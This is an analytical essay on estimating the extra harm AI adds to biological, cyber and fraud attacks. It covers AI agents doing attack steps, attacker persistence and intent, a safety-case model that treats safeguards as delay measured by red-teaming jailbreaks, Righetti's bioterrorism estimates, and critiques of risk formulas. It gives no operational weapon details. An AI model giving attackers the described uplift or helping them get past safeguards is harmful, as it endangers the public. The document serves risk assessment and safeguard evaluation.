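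The Norwegian case is strong evidence that one determined person can learn difficult practical work, but that work was chemistry. Bleek notes that the Norwegian terrorist, Anders Behring Breivik, also advocated anthrax attacks in his manifesto, and that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium. Like Aum's record, this fits Danzig's view that biology is harder than chemistry to learn from instructions, though it does not show that Breivik tried.

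SecureBio's scientists and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agree that some skills take years to learn, but disagree about whether an attacker needs them. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that instructions always have to be adapted to a new place. If so, even a simple attack requires skills from the lower half of the table. SecureBio's scientists argue that many procedures tolerate mistakes, in which case a novice may get by without adapting the instructions much.

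The obstacles also depend on the type of attack. The Soviet plant had to produce a weapon in quantity, while an individual with smaller aims would face fewer steps. The five years the state took are therefore weak evidence of how long an individual would need. A trial in which novices repeated a harmless procedure in several differently equipped laboratories would test the disagreement more directly than further historical evidence would.

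### When AI agents carry out the steps

An AI agent can act as well as answer questions, for example by running commands, using websites or operating equipment. If an agent carries out a step, the probability of success depends mainly on the agent's ability rather than the user's. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a scam email still has to find companies, send the messages and answer questions from the companies' clerks. An agent could do all of this, but the fraudster would still need an account to receive the money and a way to avoid being identified.

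Suppose an attack has three steps that require skill, and a novice has a 30 percent chance of completing each one. The novice also has a 10 percent chance of obtaining the materials and a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. The chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.14 percent. An AI agent that completes each skilled step 90 percent of the time would raise it to about 3.6 percent, 27 times as high. Even an agent that never failed a skilled step could not raise it above 5 percent unless it also made the materials easier to obtain or detection less likely.

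Agents also make Chen and colleagues' scale for rating an act's difficulty less informative. A request that would require solid technical expertise from a novice working alone might require almost none from one using an agent. The rating would then have to be based on what the user still has to do.

Cyberattacks suit AI agents because most of the work happens on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini as an agent that could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It often made errors in its commands or repeated small variations of an approach that was failing. A better model could avoid both faults without the user learning anything.

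An agent can also repeat an attempt with little effort, so even a low success rate may be enough to cause harm if failures are due to chance. Running more copies helps less if they all lack the same skill or all use a method that the target's defences block.

In biology, agents can take over the computer work more easily than the laboratory work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models consistently matched or outperformed biologists with doctorates on well-documented technical tasks, but had more mixed results on tasks that required creativity. The benchmark covers only some of the steps, and it doesn't test whether a novice could act on the agents' output.

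Automated laboratories could let AI agents do physical work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, in which agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the equipment that performs it. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies and helped when equipment failed. The demonstrations used DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. The system reduces the skill a user needs, but only because skilled people have already set it up. An attacker would need access to a laboratory like this, and its operators might notice what the attacker requested.

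#### What agents leave in place

If AI agents remove some of the need for skill, obtaining materials may become the main bottleneck in biological attacks. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the devices for making it will screen both orders and customers. It also aims for 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those passed the tests, 28 percent of suppliers would still miss a dangerous order. An attacker who could identify those suppliers would face almost no obstacle, so the paper also calls for policies that keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

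Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers it a mistake to treat materials as the main barrier to biological weapons, as analysts do for nuclear weapons, because biological materials and equipment have many legitimate uses and are widely available. She still supports export controls because they force a covert programme to combine equipment from different sources. If the equipment doesn't work well together, the programme needs more experiments and expertise. An AI agent might help solve those problems, which would make export controls less effective at slowing a programme down.

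Secrecy slows attackers in ways that an AI agent can only partly offset. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, covert programmes often organise their work so that people can't learn from each other. An agent that knows all the stages could make up for some of that lost learning. It could not remove the fear of discovery, which led Aum Shinrikyo to dismantle its weapons facilities in 1990. Police had arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult mistakenly expected a raid.

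## Who tries, how hard, and with what skill

A model's help leads to damage only when it reaches someone who wants to cause harm, lacks something the model can supply, and keeps going long enough to use it. An estimate for the average user doesn't account for how often one person has all three traits.

Two invented towns show how large the error can be. Each has 1,000 residents, of whom 100 are practised writers who would succeed at invoice fraud half the time, with or without a chatbot. The other 900 would never succeed alone but would succeed 10 percent of the time with a chatbot. Access to a chatbot therefore raises the average resident's chance of success by 9 percentage points in both towns. Ten residents of each town want to commit the fraud, and each tries once.

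| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10 skilled | 10 unskilled |
| Payments without the chatbot | 5 | 0 |
| Payments with the chatbot | 5 | 1 |
| Added loss at 2,000 euros per payment | 0 | 2,000 euros |

Multiplying the average rise by ten fraudsters gives a prediction of 0.9 extra payments in each town. This prediction would be right only if the fraudsters had the same mix of skills as everyone else, one skilled and nine unskilled. Town A loses five times as much money as town B, but the chatbot causes none of town A's loss.

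Many researchers expect AI to matter most in places like town B, where people have the intent but not the skill. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues expect low-skill opportunists to gain the most from AI-written code in cyberattacks. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, biological attacks are rare partly because motivated people seldom have the necessary expertise and resources. US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, but Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says in the article that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use such a weapon.

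Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for the article nevertheless worried more about skilled attackers, because a disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. They were comparing each person's total chance of success, but the harm AI adds depends on how much it raises that chance and how many people of each kind try. Suppose AI raises the virologist's chance of success from 30 to 35 percent and the untrained person's from 0.1 to 2 percent. The virologist gains more, 5 percentage points against 1.9, but if more than about 2.6 untrained people try for every virologist who does, the untrained group accounts for more of the added harm.

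### Time as the measure of effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use time to connect intent, skill and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers, from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations, consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count a novice as making an attempt only after more than two weeks of trying to cause large-scale harm. Their model has these inputs:

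- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- *f(t)* describes how attackers are distributed by the time *t* they are willing to invest.
- *p₀(t)*, *p₁(t)* and *p₂(t)* are the chances of success after investing time *t* without the AI, with an unrestricted AI, and with a safeguarded AI.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unrestricted AI.
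- *E(r)* is the total time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

In this notation, with one correction explained below, the four equations are:

1. *U* = *R₂* − *R₀*
2. *R₀* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p₀(t)* *f(t)* d*t*
3. *R₂* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p₂(t)* *f(t)* d*t*
4. *p₂*(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p₁*(*r*/*Q*)

*R₀* is the expected damage per year without the AI, *R₂* is the same with the safeguarded AI, and *U* is the added harm. Each integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, weighting each possible length of time by the share of attackers who invest it.

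Equation 4 models safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unrestricted model makes five requests a day, so that 150 requests take 30 days. If getting those requests past safeguards would take another 60 days, a novice using the safeguarded model has the same chance of success after 90 days as the unrestricted novice has after 30.

To estimate the delay, a developer would hire a red team to attack the safeguards and record how many requests each member gets answered over time. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model gives. A separate group tests how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this link between safeguard tests and risk estimates as its key contribution.

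#### A worked example

In this invented example, ten novices a year make an attempt. With only three possible lengths of time, the integral becomes a sum.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unrestricted AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
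| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.08** | **0.41** | **0.15** |

With unrestricted AI, the expected number of successes a year is 10 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.41, or about one every two and a half years. Without AI, there would be about one every 12 years. The unrestricted model adds 0.33 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.07, so the safeguards remove nearly 80 percent of the added harm. Multiplying by *D* converts these figures into damage.

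The safeguards work here because most attackers give up early. An attacker who has a 1 percent chance of success after three months with safeguards would have had the same chance after one month without them, a delay of two months. People who would have quit by then gain nothing from the AI. The whole 0.07 comes from the 10 percent of attackers who persist for a year.

The result depends heavily on how long the attackers persist, even if nothing else changes. If all ten gave up after one month, the safeguarded model would add no successes. If all ten persisted for a year, it would add 0.7 a year, ten times as many as in the example.

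#### Two corrections

In equation 2, Clymer and colleagues print the success curve for unrestricted AI, *p₁(t)*, where the curve for no AI, *p₀(t)*, belongs. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they list *p₀(t)* as an input but never use it in an equation. In the example, anyone who copied the printed formula would get an added harm of 0.15 − 0.41 = −0.26 successes a year, which would mean that releasing the safeguarded model prevented attacks.

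The equations also need a lower limit on *p₂(t)*. Suppose much stronger safeguards delayed attackers so long that a year's work achieved only what one month achieves with the unrestricted model. Equation 4 would then give the year-long attackers a 1 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent without any AI. Total successes would fall to 0.01 a year, below the 0.08 expected without AI. But an attacker can ignore the model and use a library, so the simplest repair is to use the higher of *p₂(t)* and *p₀(t)* at each point in time, which makes the added harm zero in this case. Some attackers would waste months on jailbreaks and do worse than they would have done alone, but a cautious developer should not count on that.

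#### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, at an even rate.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unrestricted model, but spend extra time getting past the safeguards.
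6. Novices aim to complete a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is easy for some assumptions. For example, the red team may answer the easiest requests first, which a real attacker following a plan could not do. For the sixth, a developer can choose a high number of daily requests, though the number would have to be very high if attackers use AI agents that can send thousands.

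The second assumption is harder to make conservative. Suppose the AI encourages more people to try, so that attempts rise from 10 to 20 a year. The safeguarded model then leads to 0.3 successes, and the added harm is 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 successes, three times the original estimate. The higher number of attempts belongs only in equation 3. Setting *a* to 20 throughout would also double the successes expected without AI, reducing the estimate of added harm to 0.14.

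The fourth assumption rules out AI making successful attacks more damaging. If successes with the AI did 50 percent more damage, the added harm in the example would roughly double. The third assumption affects how successes cluster. It does not affect their expected number, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. If attackers share a jailbreak, years with several successes become more likely, even if the average stays the same.

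The researchers also simulated the publication of a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to turn the model's answers into damage. A developer who promised to respond within a month would therefore be fast enough. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, and the argument fails for attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. Clymer and colleagues call their whole analysis a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

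### How long attackers persist

Luca Righetti of GovAI has tried to estimate one of those parameters from evidence. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. The estimate combines past terrorist plots, most of them unrelated to biology, with a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters. Of those who make a serious start, these shares keep going:

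| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 46–58% | 37–64% | 5–45% | 5–25% |
| Survey | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Righetti's rule of thumb is that about half the attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Past cases suggest that attackers persist longer than this, but longer plots were probably also more likely to be noticed. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. This is weak evidence about attackers, but it shows that quitting early is common even when the goal is legal.

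The survey also asked how likely someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would be to produce an influenza virus in a working laboratory. The median answers were 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after a year. Righetti combines these with the rate of quitting and calculates that people who persist for at least a year would account for 63 percent of the successes, though they are a small minority of those who start. AI would therefore have to help people within three to six months to make a large difference, and a model that shortened a five-year project to four would hardly affect novices.

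People who keep trying can also become more skilled. Righetti stops the estimate at two years because someone who spent longer learning laboratory work could have earned a doctorate instead. The novice and expert categories are therefore most useful for short attempts.

### How many people try

The number of attempts is harder to estimate than persistence, because very few people have tried to cause mass death with a disease. Righetti compares several kinds of event and calculates how often one occurs per person per year:

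| Event | Cases | Population | Annual rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of a biological agent other than a toxin | 13 from 1993 to 2024, about half by people with degrees | 21 million people with relevant degrees | 1 in 100 million |
| Plot to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 175 million US adults | 1 in 400 million |
| Mass shooting in the US | 845 from 1976 to 2018 | 250 million US adults | 1 in 12 million |
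| Murder-suicide by an airline pilot | 6 from 1970 to 2024 | 333,000 pilots | 1 in 3 million |

These cases all differ from an attempt to start an epidemic. Most people who sought a biological agent wanted one that does not spread from person to person, and a pilot can kill passengers without months of preparation. Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are less than a tenth as common as mass shootings or pilot murder-suicides, and that their rate may be close to that of assassinations.

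Another method estimates how often attempts occur by multiplying the number of people whose ideology might justify an epidemic by the share who support violence, the share of those who act on it in a year, and the share who would choose a disease as their weapon. For the United States, the median estimate is one attempt every ten years, but the range is from about two a year to one in nearly 200 years. Righetti considers the result too low because some mass killers have no clear ideology.

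The final estimate of harm is directly proportional to whichever of these figures is used, and Righetti's figures are inconsistent. Righetti puts the assassination rate at 32 per 400 million person-years in the main text but calculates one per 400 million in the appendix, which matches the underlying data. In the appendix, Righetti concludes that about 1 person in a billion would seriously attempt to start an epidemic in a given year, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The main model uses about 1 in 33 million for people with science degrees, which is above the top of that range. Righetti says the parameter requires subjective judgement, and using the appendix's figure instead would give about a thirtieth as many expected attempts from this group.

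Righetti assumes a rate ten times as high, 0.3 per million a year, for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. They are more aware of what a disease could do, and a person who expects to succeed has more reason to try. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, was an anthrax researcher, though one case is weak evidence of the size of the difference. If intent does rise with skill, multiplying average intent by average skill will understate total harm. In that case, the harm that AI adds will tend to be smaller than one would expect from the number of attempts, because more of those who try need little help.

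#### Attempts nobody sees

Public records leave out plots that people abandon and many that the police stop quietly. In the United States, no rule requires state and local police to report every ideologically motivated crime they prevent. Righetti found about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin in the US this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt sure that more than ten people a year intended to use it, at least 30 times the publicly known rate.

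Even a record with no known attempts limits how frequent attempts are likely to be. If attempts occur at random at a steady rate and nobody observes any in 30 years, the rate is unlikely to be above one a decade, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5 percent. But if only one attempt in 30 becomes public, the limit rises to three a year.

Correcting for unseen attempts raises the estimated number of attempts but not necessarily the number of successes. In the worked example, suppose investigators discovered another 30 people a year who had each quit within a week. The number of attempts would rise from 10 to 40 and the average chance of success would fall to a quarter of its earlier value, leaving the expected number of successes unchanged. An analyst who multiplies a count that includes brief efforts by a success rate for people who persist will overestimate the number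 of successes. The count and the rate have to use the same definition of an attempt, but definitions often differ. Clymer and colleagues require more than two weeks of effort, while Righetti requires at least a month.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that publicity about one attack can inspire others. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have increased the interest of al-Qaeda or Islamic State in biological weapons. Misuse reports from AI companies also provide evidence of intent, but only for the people the companies notice.

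### When attackers adapt

All these estimates multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and by the damage. US government analysts have long used a similar formula for terrorism, which multiplies "threat" (the probability of an attack), "vulnerability" (the probability that it succeeds) and "consequence" (the damage). *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the formula fails because its terms depend on each other and because attackers adapt.

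Dependence between threat and vulnerability can reverse a risk ranking. In an invented example, one port is completely open to attack on half of all days and completely secure on the rest. An attacker who knows which days are which attacks on every open day and no others, and always succeeds, so a successful attack occurs on 50 percent of days. Threat and vulnerability each average 50 percent, but multiplying them gives only 25 percent. At a second port, both are 60 percent every day, which gives 36 percent. The formula therefore ranks the second port as riskier, although the first suffers more successful attacks.

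AI could create the same link between threat and vulnerability by making attacks easier and so attracting more people. Righetti allows for this in a scenario in which AI increases the share of people with science degrees who could produce an influenza virus from 1 to 11 percent. Righetti also doubles the rate at which they try, based on judgement rather than measurement, so successes rise 22-fold instead of 11-fold.

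Attackers can also switch methods when something blocks them. Suppose ten attackers each have a 5 percent chance of success with a method that would kill 100 people, for 50 expected deaths. If safeguards reduce that chance to 1 percent and all ten keep using the method, there are 10 expected deaths. But if they all switch to a method with a 10 percent chance of killing 20 people, there are 20 expected deaths, so the safeguards prevent 30 instead of 40.

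If attackers wanted to kill as many people as possible and judged their options correctly, switching methods would never make matters worse, because they would already be using the deadliest one. Aum Shinrikyo misjudged its options, and killed people only after it gave up on biological weapons and turned to sarin. A safeguard that persuades an incompetent attacker to abandon a hopeless plan could therefore do harm, although a developer can hardly rely on knowing which plans are hopeless.

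#### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers, unlike earthquakes and engine failures, can learn and can even read the risk assessment. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two and little chance of success with the bottom two will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might choose the attack ranked first, in which case even a random ranking would predict the attack correctly.

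Their main example does not require the attacker to see the assessment. An attacker can afford one of two plans, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with 60 percent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success. The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out beforehand:

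| The attacker can learn | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, heavy defence against B | Expected deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't learn more chooses B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If research can reveal whether B will work, the attacker switches to A in the 40 percent of cases where B won't work. Defending against both is then better. In the last row, Brown and Cox assume that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work, which makes concentrating on B much worse.

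They describe the last row as the case with the lowest risk, because it is the only one in which the attacker might learn that neither plan will work and decide not to attack. The chance of an attack there falls to 72 percent, but every attack succeeds. Without research, the attacker always attacks but succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Better information therefore raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 percent, even though it reduces attempts. An AI that gave honest advice about which plans would fail could have the same effect, and an analyst who counted only attempts would mistake it for an improvement.

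#### The replies of risk analysts

Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended the formula as a useful first approximation. In a published response, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show whether the alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cite research in which experts' forecasts of political events did slightly worse than random guesses.

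A counterexample shows that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but not how often it does so in practice. Ezell's doubt about scaling also applies to the alternatives. Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the best result. A developer using such a model would ask where attackers would go after each change to its safeguards, which still requires guessing what attackers want and know. According to *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011), analysts can represent terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices by the attacker. In advice to the US Department of Homeland Security that cites Cox's paper, the National Academies warned that pitfalls in risk-analysis tools are sometimes minor but can invalidate the results.

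When the attacker's knowledge is unknown, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. In the table, light defence against both plans leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while concentrating on B could lead to 342,000. The cautious choice leads to 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker knows nothing.

Adaptation can also reduce harm, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can be deterred. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could discourage attacks by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe include reporting users to the police, but the model represents account bans only as lost time. If half of the ten attackers in the worked example avoided the AI for fear of being reported and carried on without it, the added harm would fall from 0.07 to 0.035 successes a year. It would fall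 further if some of them gave up the attack.

No data exist on how strongly attackers would respond to a given model, but a developer may not need a precise figure. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. Suppose the developer in the worked example tolerates up to 0.25 added successes a year. The safeguarded model adds 0.07 if attempts stay the same and 0.22 if they double, so the developer would release it in either case. If attempts tripled, it would add 0.37, and the decision would depend on whether a tripling was plausible.

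## Estimates that cover the whole chain

An estimate of expected harm needs a value for every step, from the number of people who might try to the damage they would do. The most complete attempt for biology concerns individuals or very small groups who build a virus and release it to start an epidemic. To calculate the expected deaths per year, Righetti multiplies six parameters:

1. **Actors:** how many people have a given level of training and enough money for the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
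2. **Laboratory success:** the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, allowing for how soon most people give up.
3. **Operational success:** the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining restricted materials and avoiding the police.
4. **Radicalisation:** the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year.
5. **Escalation:** the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people.
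6. **Damage:** the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups, because biologists with doctorates are more likely to succeed than people without degrees, but there are far fewer of them. The estimate also covers a future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9, twice the score of teams with only internet access in an earlier study.

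The arrows in this table show what changes when AI passes both tests. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
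| Releases per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row adds up to 0.0079 releases a year without the AI and 0.0564 with it. Righetti puts the chance that a release escalates into an epidemic at about 20 percent, so the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.13 percent. In Righetti's own simulation, the probability rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life, Righetti values the loss from the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

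In a third scenario, where AI also helps attackers find viruses that spread well among people, Righetti estimates a yearly probability of 1.3 percent and 52,000 expected deaths. Expected deaths rise much more than the probability because Righetti also assumes these epidemics would kill four times as many people.

### What produces the sevenfold rise

In this estimate, the people with doctorates account for about three quarters of the releases without the AI, although they are the smallest group. With the AI, about 60 percent of the releases come from the science graduates, a larger group who previously lacked the skill.

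A trial like the one in the first test would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in the graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent. That change alone would raise the yearly probability from 0.16 to 0.47 percent, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from effects that Righetti adds by judgement. An AI that can teach graduates would probably also help biologists and people without degrees, and more people might try if they expected to succeed.

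The second test has no effect on the numbers. Righetti assumes that better planning would raise operational success, but that people who needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less capable than those who had managed it alone, and these two effects roughly cancel.

The size of the rise also depends on how much more often biologists make attempts than other people. If people with doctorates were no more inclined to try than science graduates, the probability would be 0.05 percent without the AI and 0.9 percent with it, a 17-fold increase. The probability with the AI hardly changes, but the baseline falls by two thirds, because most of the baseline estimate comes from assuming that biologists try ten times as often.

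### The row about people who are "caught or stopped"

In the summary tables, Righetti labels the operational parameter as the share of people who would still be caught or stopped, and gives about 67 percent for people with doctorates and 26 or 33 percent for the other groups. Taken literally, this label implies that trained biologists would fail at this stage more than twice as often as novices, which contradicts Righetti's argument that biologists can give more believable reasons for what they order.

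A more detailed table in the same report lists 65, 26 and 26 percent as success rates, and the arithmetic supports this reading. If they were failure rates, about 300,000 people could make and release a virus without the AI, and the yearly probability with AI would be about 2.7 percent. Treating them as success rates gives about 124,000 people and 1.13 percent, which is much closer to the 89,000 people and 1.05 percent that Righetti reports.

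In a second inconsistency, Righetti writes that the success rate for novices should be raised to 50 percent because those who get through the laboratory work are unusually capable, but the tables use 26 percent. With 50 percent for the two less-trained groups, the yearly probability would be about 0.2 percent without the AI and 2 percent with it.

### Medians and means

Even when read correctly, the published inputs don't multiply to the published death estimate. A yearly probability of 0.15 percent times 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, almost twice the 2,000 that Righetti reports. The difference comes mainly from the kind of average used.

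Righetti gives a range for each parameter, draws values at random from these ranges 100,000 times, and reports the median result, which half of the simulations exceed. The median can be far below the mean when a few results are very large. In this simplified example, the yearly probability and the number of deaths each have three equally likely values, and the cells show expected deaths per year:

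| Yearly probability | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.15% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 1.1% | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |

The median of the nine results is 1,500, but their mean is about 15,700 because the worst combination contributes more than three quarters of the total. Multiplying the median probability by the mean number of deaths, 3.7 million, gives 5,550, which is neither the median nor the mean of the results.

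Righetti's inputs mix means and medians in the same way. The 2.5 million deaths look like a mean. Righetti gives a 90 percent range of 100,000 to 10 million and mostly uses lognormal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. But the 0.15 percent is a median. Multiplying it by the median number of deaths gives 1,500 a year, reasonably close to the reported 2,000.

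The medians for separate groups also can't simply be added to get the median for all of them. Righetti's medians for the yearly chance of an attack are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 percent for the three groups, which sum to 0.5 percent, but the median for all three together is about 1 percent. The simulated total is high whenever any one group's figure is high, so its median exceeds the sum of the three medians, though rounding probably explains some of the gap.

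Righetti's "expected deaths" understate expected harm, which is by definition a mean. Righetti's 90 percent ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without the AI and about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. If the results are roughly lognormal, the mean is about 9,000 without the AI and between 60,000 and 80,000 with it, so the AI would add at least 50,000 expected deaths a year, not 12,000. But these means depend heavily on the few simulations in which every parameter is near its worst value, and there is little evidence about how likely that combination is.

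### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave their own values for each parameter. They could also replace the product of their parameters with a final judgement. Their median yearly probability was 0.1 percent without the AI and 0.6 percent with it, and their median expected deaths were 2,000 without it and 8,000 with it.

This is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and figures first. Even so, they disagreed so widely that for some parameters one reviewer's 90 percent range did not overlap with another's. The group's uncertainty also grew with each stage of the calculation. Its range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic, and a thousand for deaths.

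Among the specialists alone, the median probability tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but the median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The two medians can rise by different amounts because they come from separate questions, and the same specialist may not give the median answer to both.

### Comparing the assumption with the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial is the closest test of Righetti's assumption that AI could give an extra 10 in 100 people the necessary laboratory skill. The AI group did slightly worse than the web group, with 5.2 against 6.6 percent completing the core tasks. For a typical single task, however, the trial's Bayesian model estimated that the AI group's success rate could be as high as 2.62 times the web group's. If that ratio also applied to completing all the core tasks, the AI group's rate would be about 17 percent, 11 points above the web group's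 6.6 percent. On this calculation, the trial does not exclude a gain as large as the one Righetti assumes.

But this calculation applies a ratio measured on single tasks and assumes the web group's rate is exact. The completion rates themselves suggest a smaller gain. The AI group's true rate is unlikely to be above 13 percent, and a standard 95 percent interval for the difference between the two groups runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. A 10-point gain is therefore unlikely for the tasks, people and AI models in the trial.

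Righetti's scenario differs in all three. The imagined trial lasts three months instead of eight weeks, and its participants have science degrees, whereas Active Site's were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Righetti's participants must complete the whole process for an influenza virus, which is probably harder than Active Site's three separate tasks with harmless materials. The scenario also concerns future AI, which may give better advice than the models Active Site tested.

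Applying a trial's result to the risk estimate raises a further problem. A trial pays people to keep going, but by Righetti's own figures only about a third of attackers who put in one month would stay for three. Righetti still adds the full 10 points to the success rate of all graduates who try. If only those who stayed for three months gained 10 points, the rate would rise to about 4 percent instead of 11, and the yearly probability with AI would be about 0.7 percent. That probability would be higher if people who stayed longer than three months gained more than 10 points, which is plausible.

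### Asking for the final probability directly

Another approach is to ask people directly for the probability of the outcome, without estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached various capabilities. Righetti took some of the evidence on persistence and skill from the same survey.

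| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute describes the generalist forecasters' results as similar to the experts'. The two groups therefore agreed more closely here than they later did about the Active Site trial, where the virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result.

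The forecasts in the second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The forecast is higher for the test score, which is only indirect evidence that AI could help a novice, than for the third row, where half of novices have gained the skill. The difference is small and may be noise. But if people judged these scenarios by how much the capability would contribute to an epidemic, the third row's forecast should be clearly higher.

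#### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A forecast conditional on a capability estimates how likely an epidemic is if we learn that AI has that capability. A developer needs to know how much the capability itself would change the probability of an epidemic. The two can differ because learning that AI has passed a test is also evidence about the rest of the world. For example, it suggests that AI has progressed quickly in general, that biological design software has improved too, and that more people are using both.

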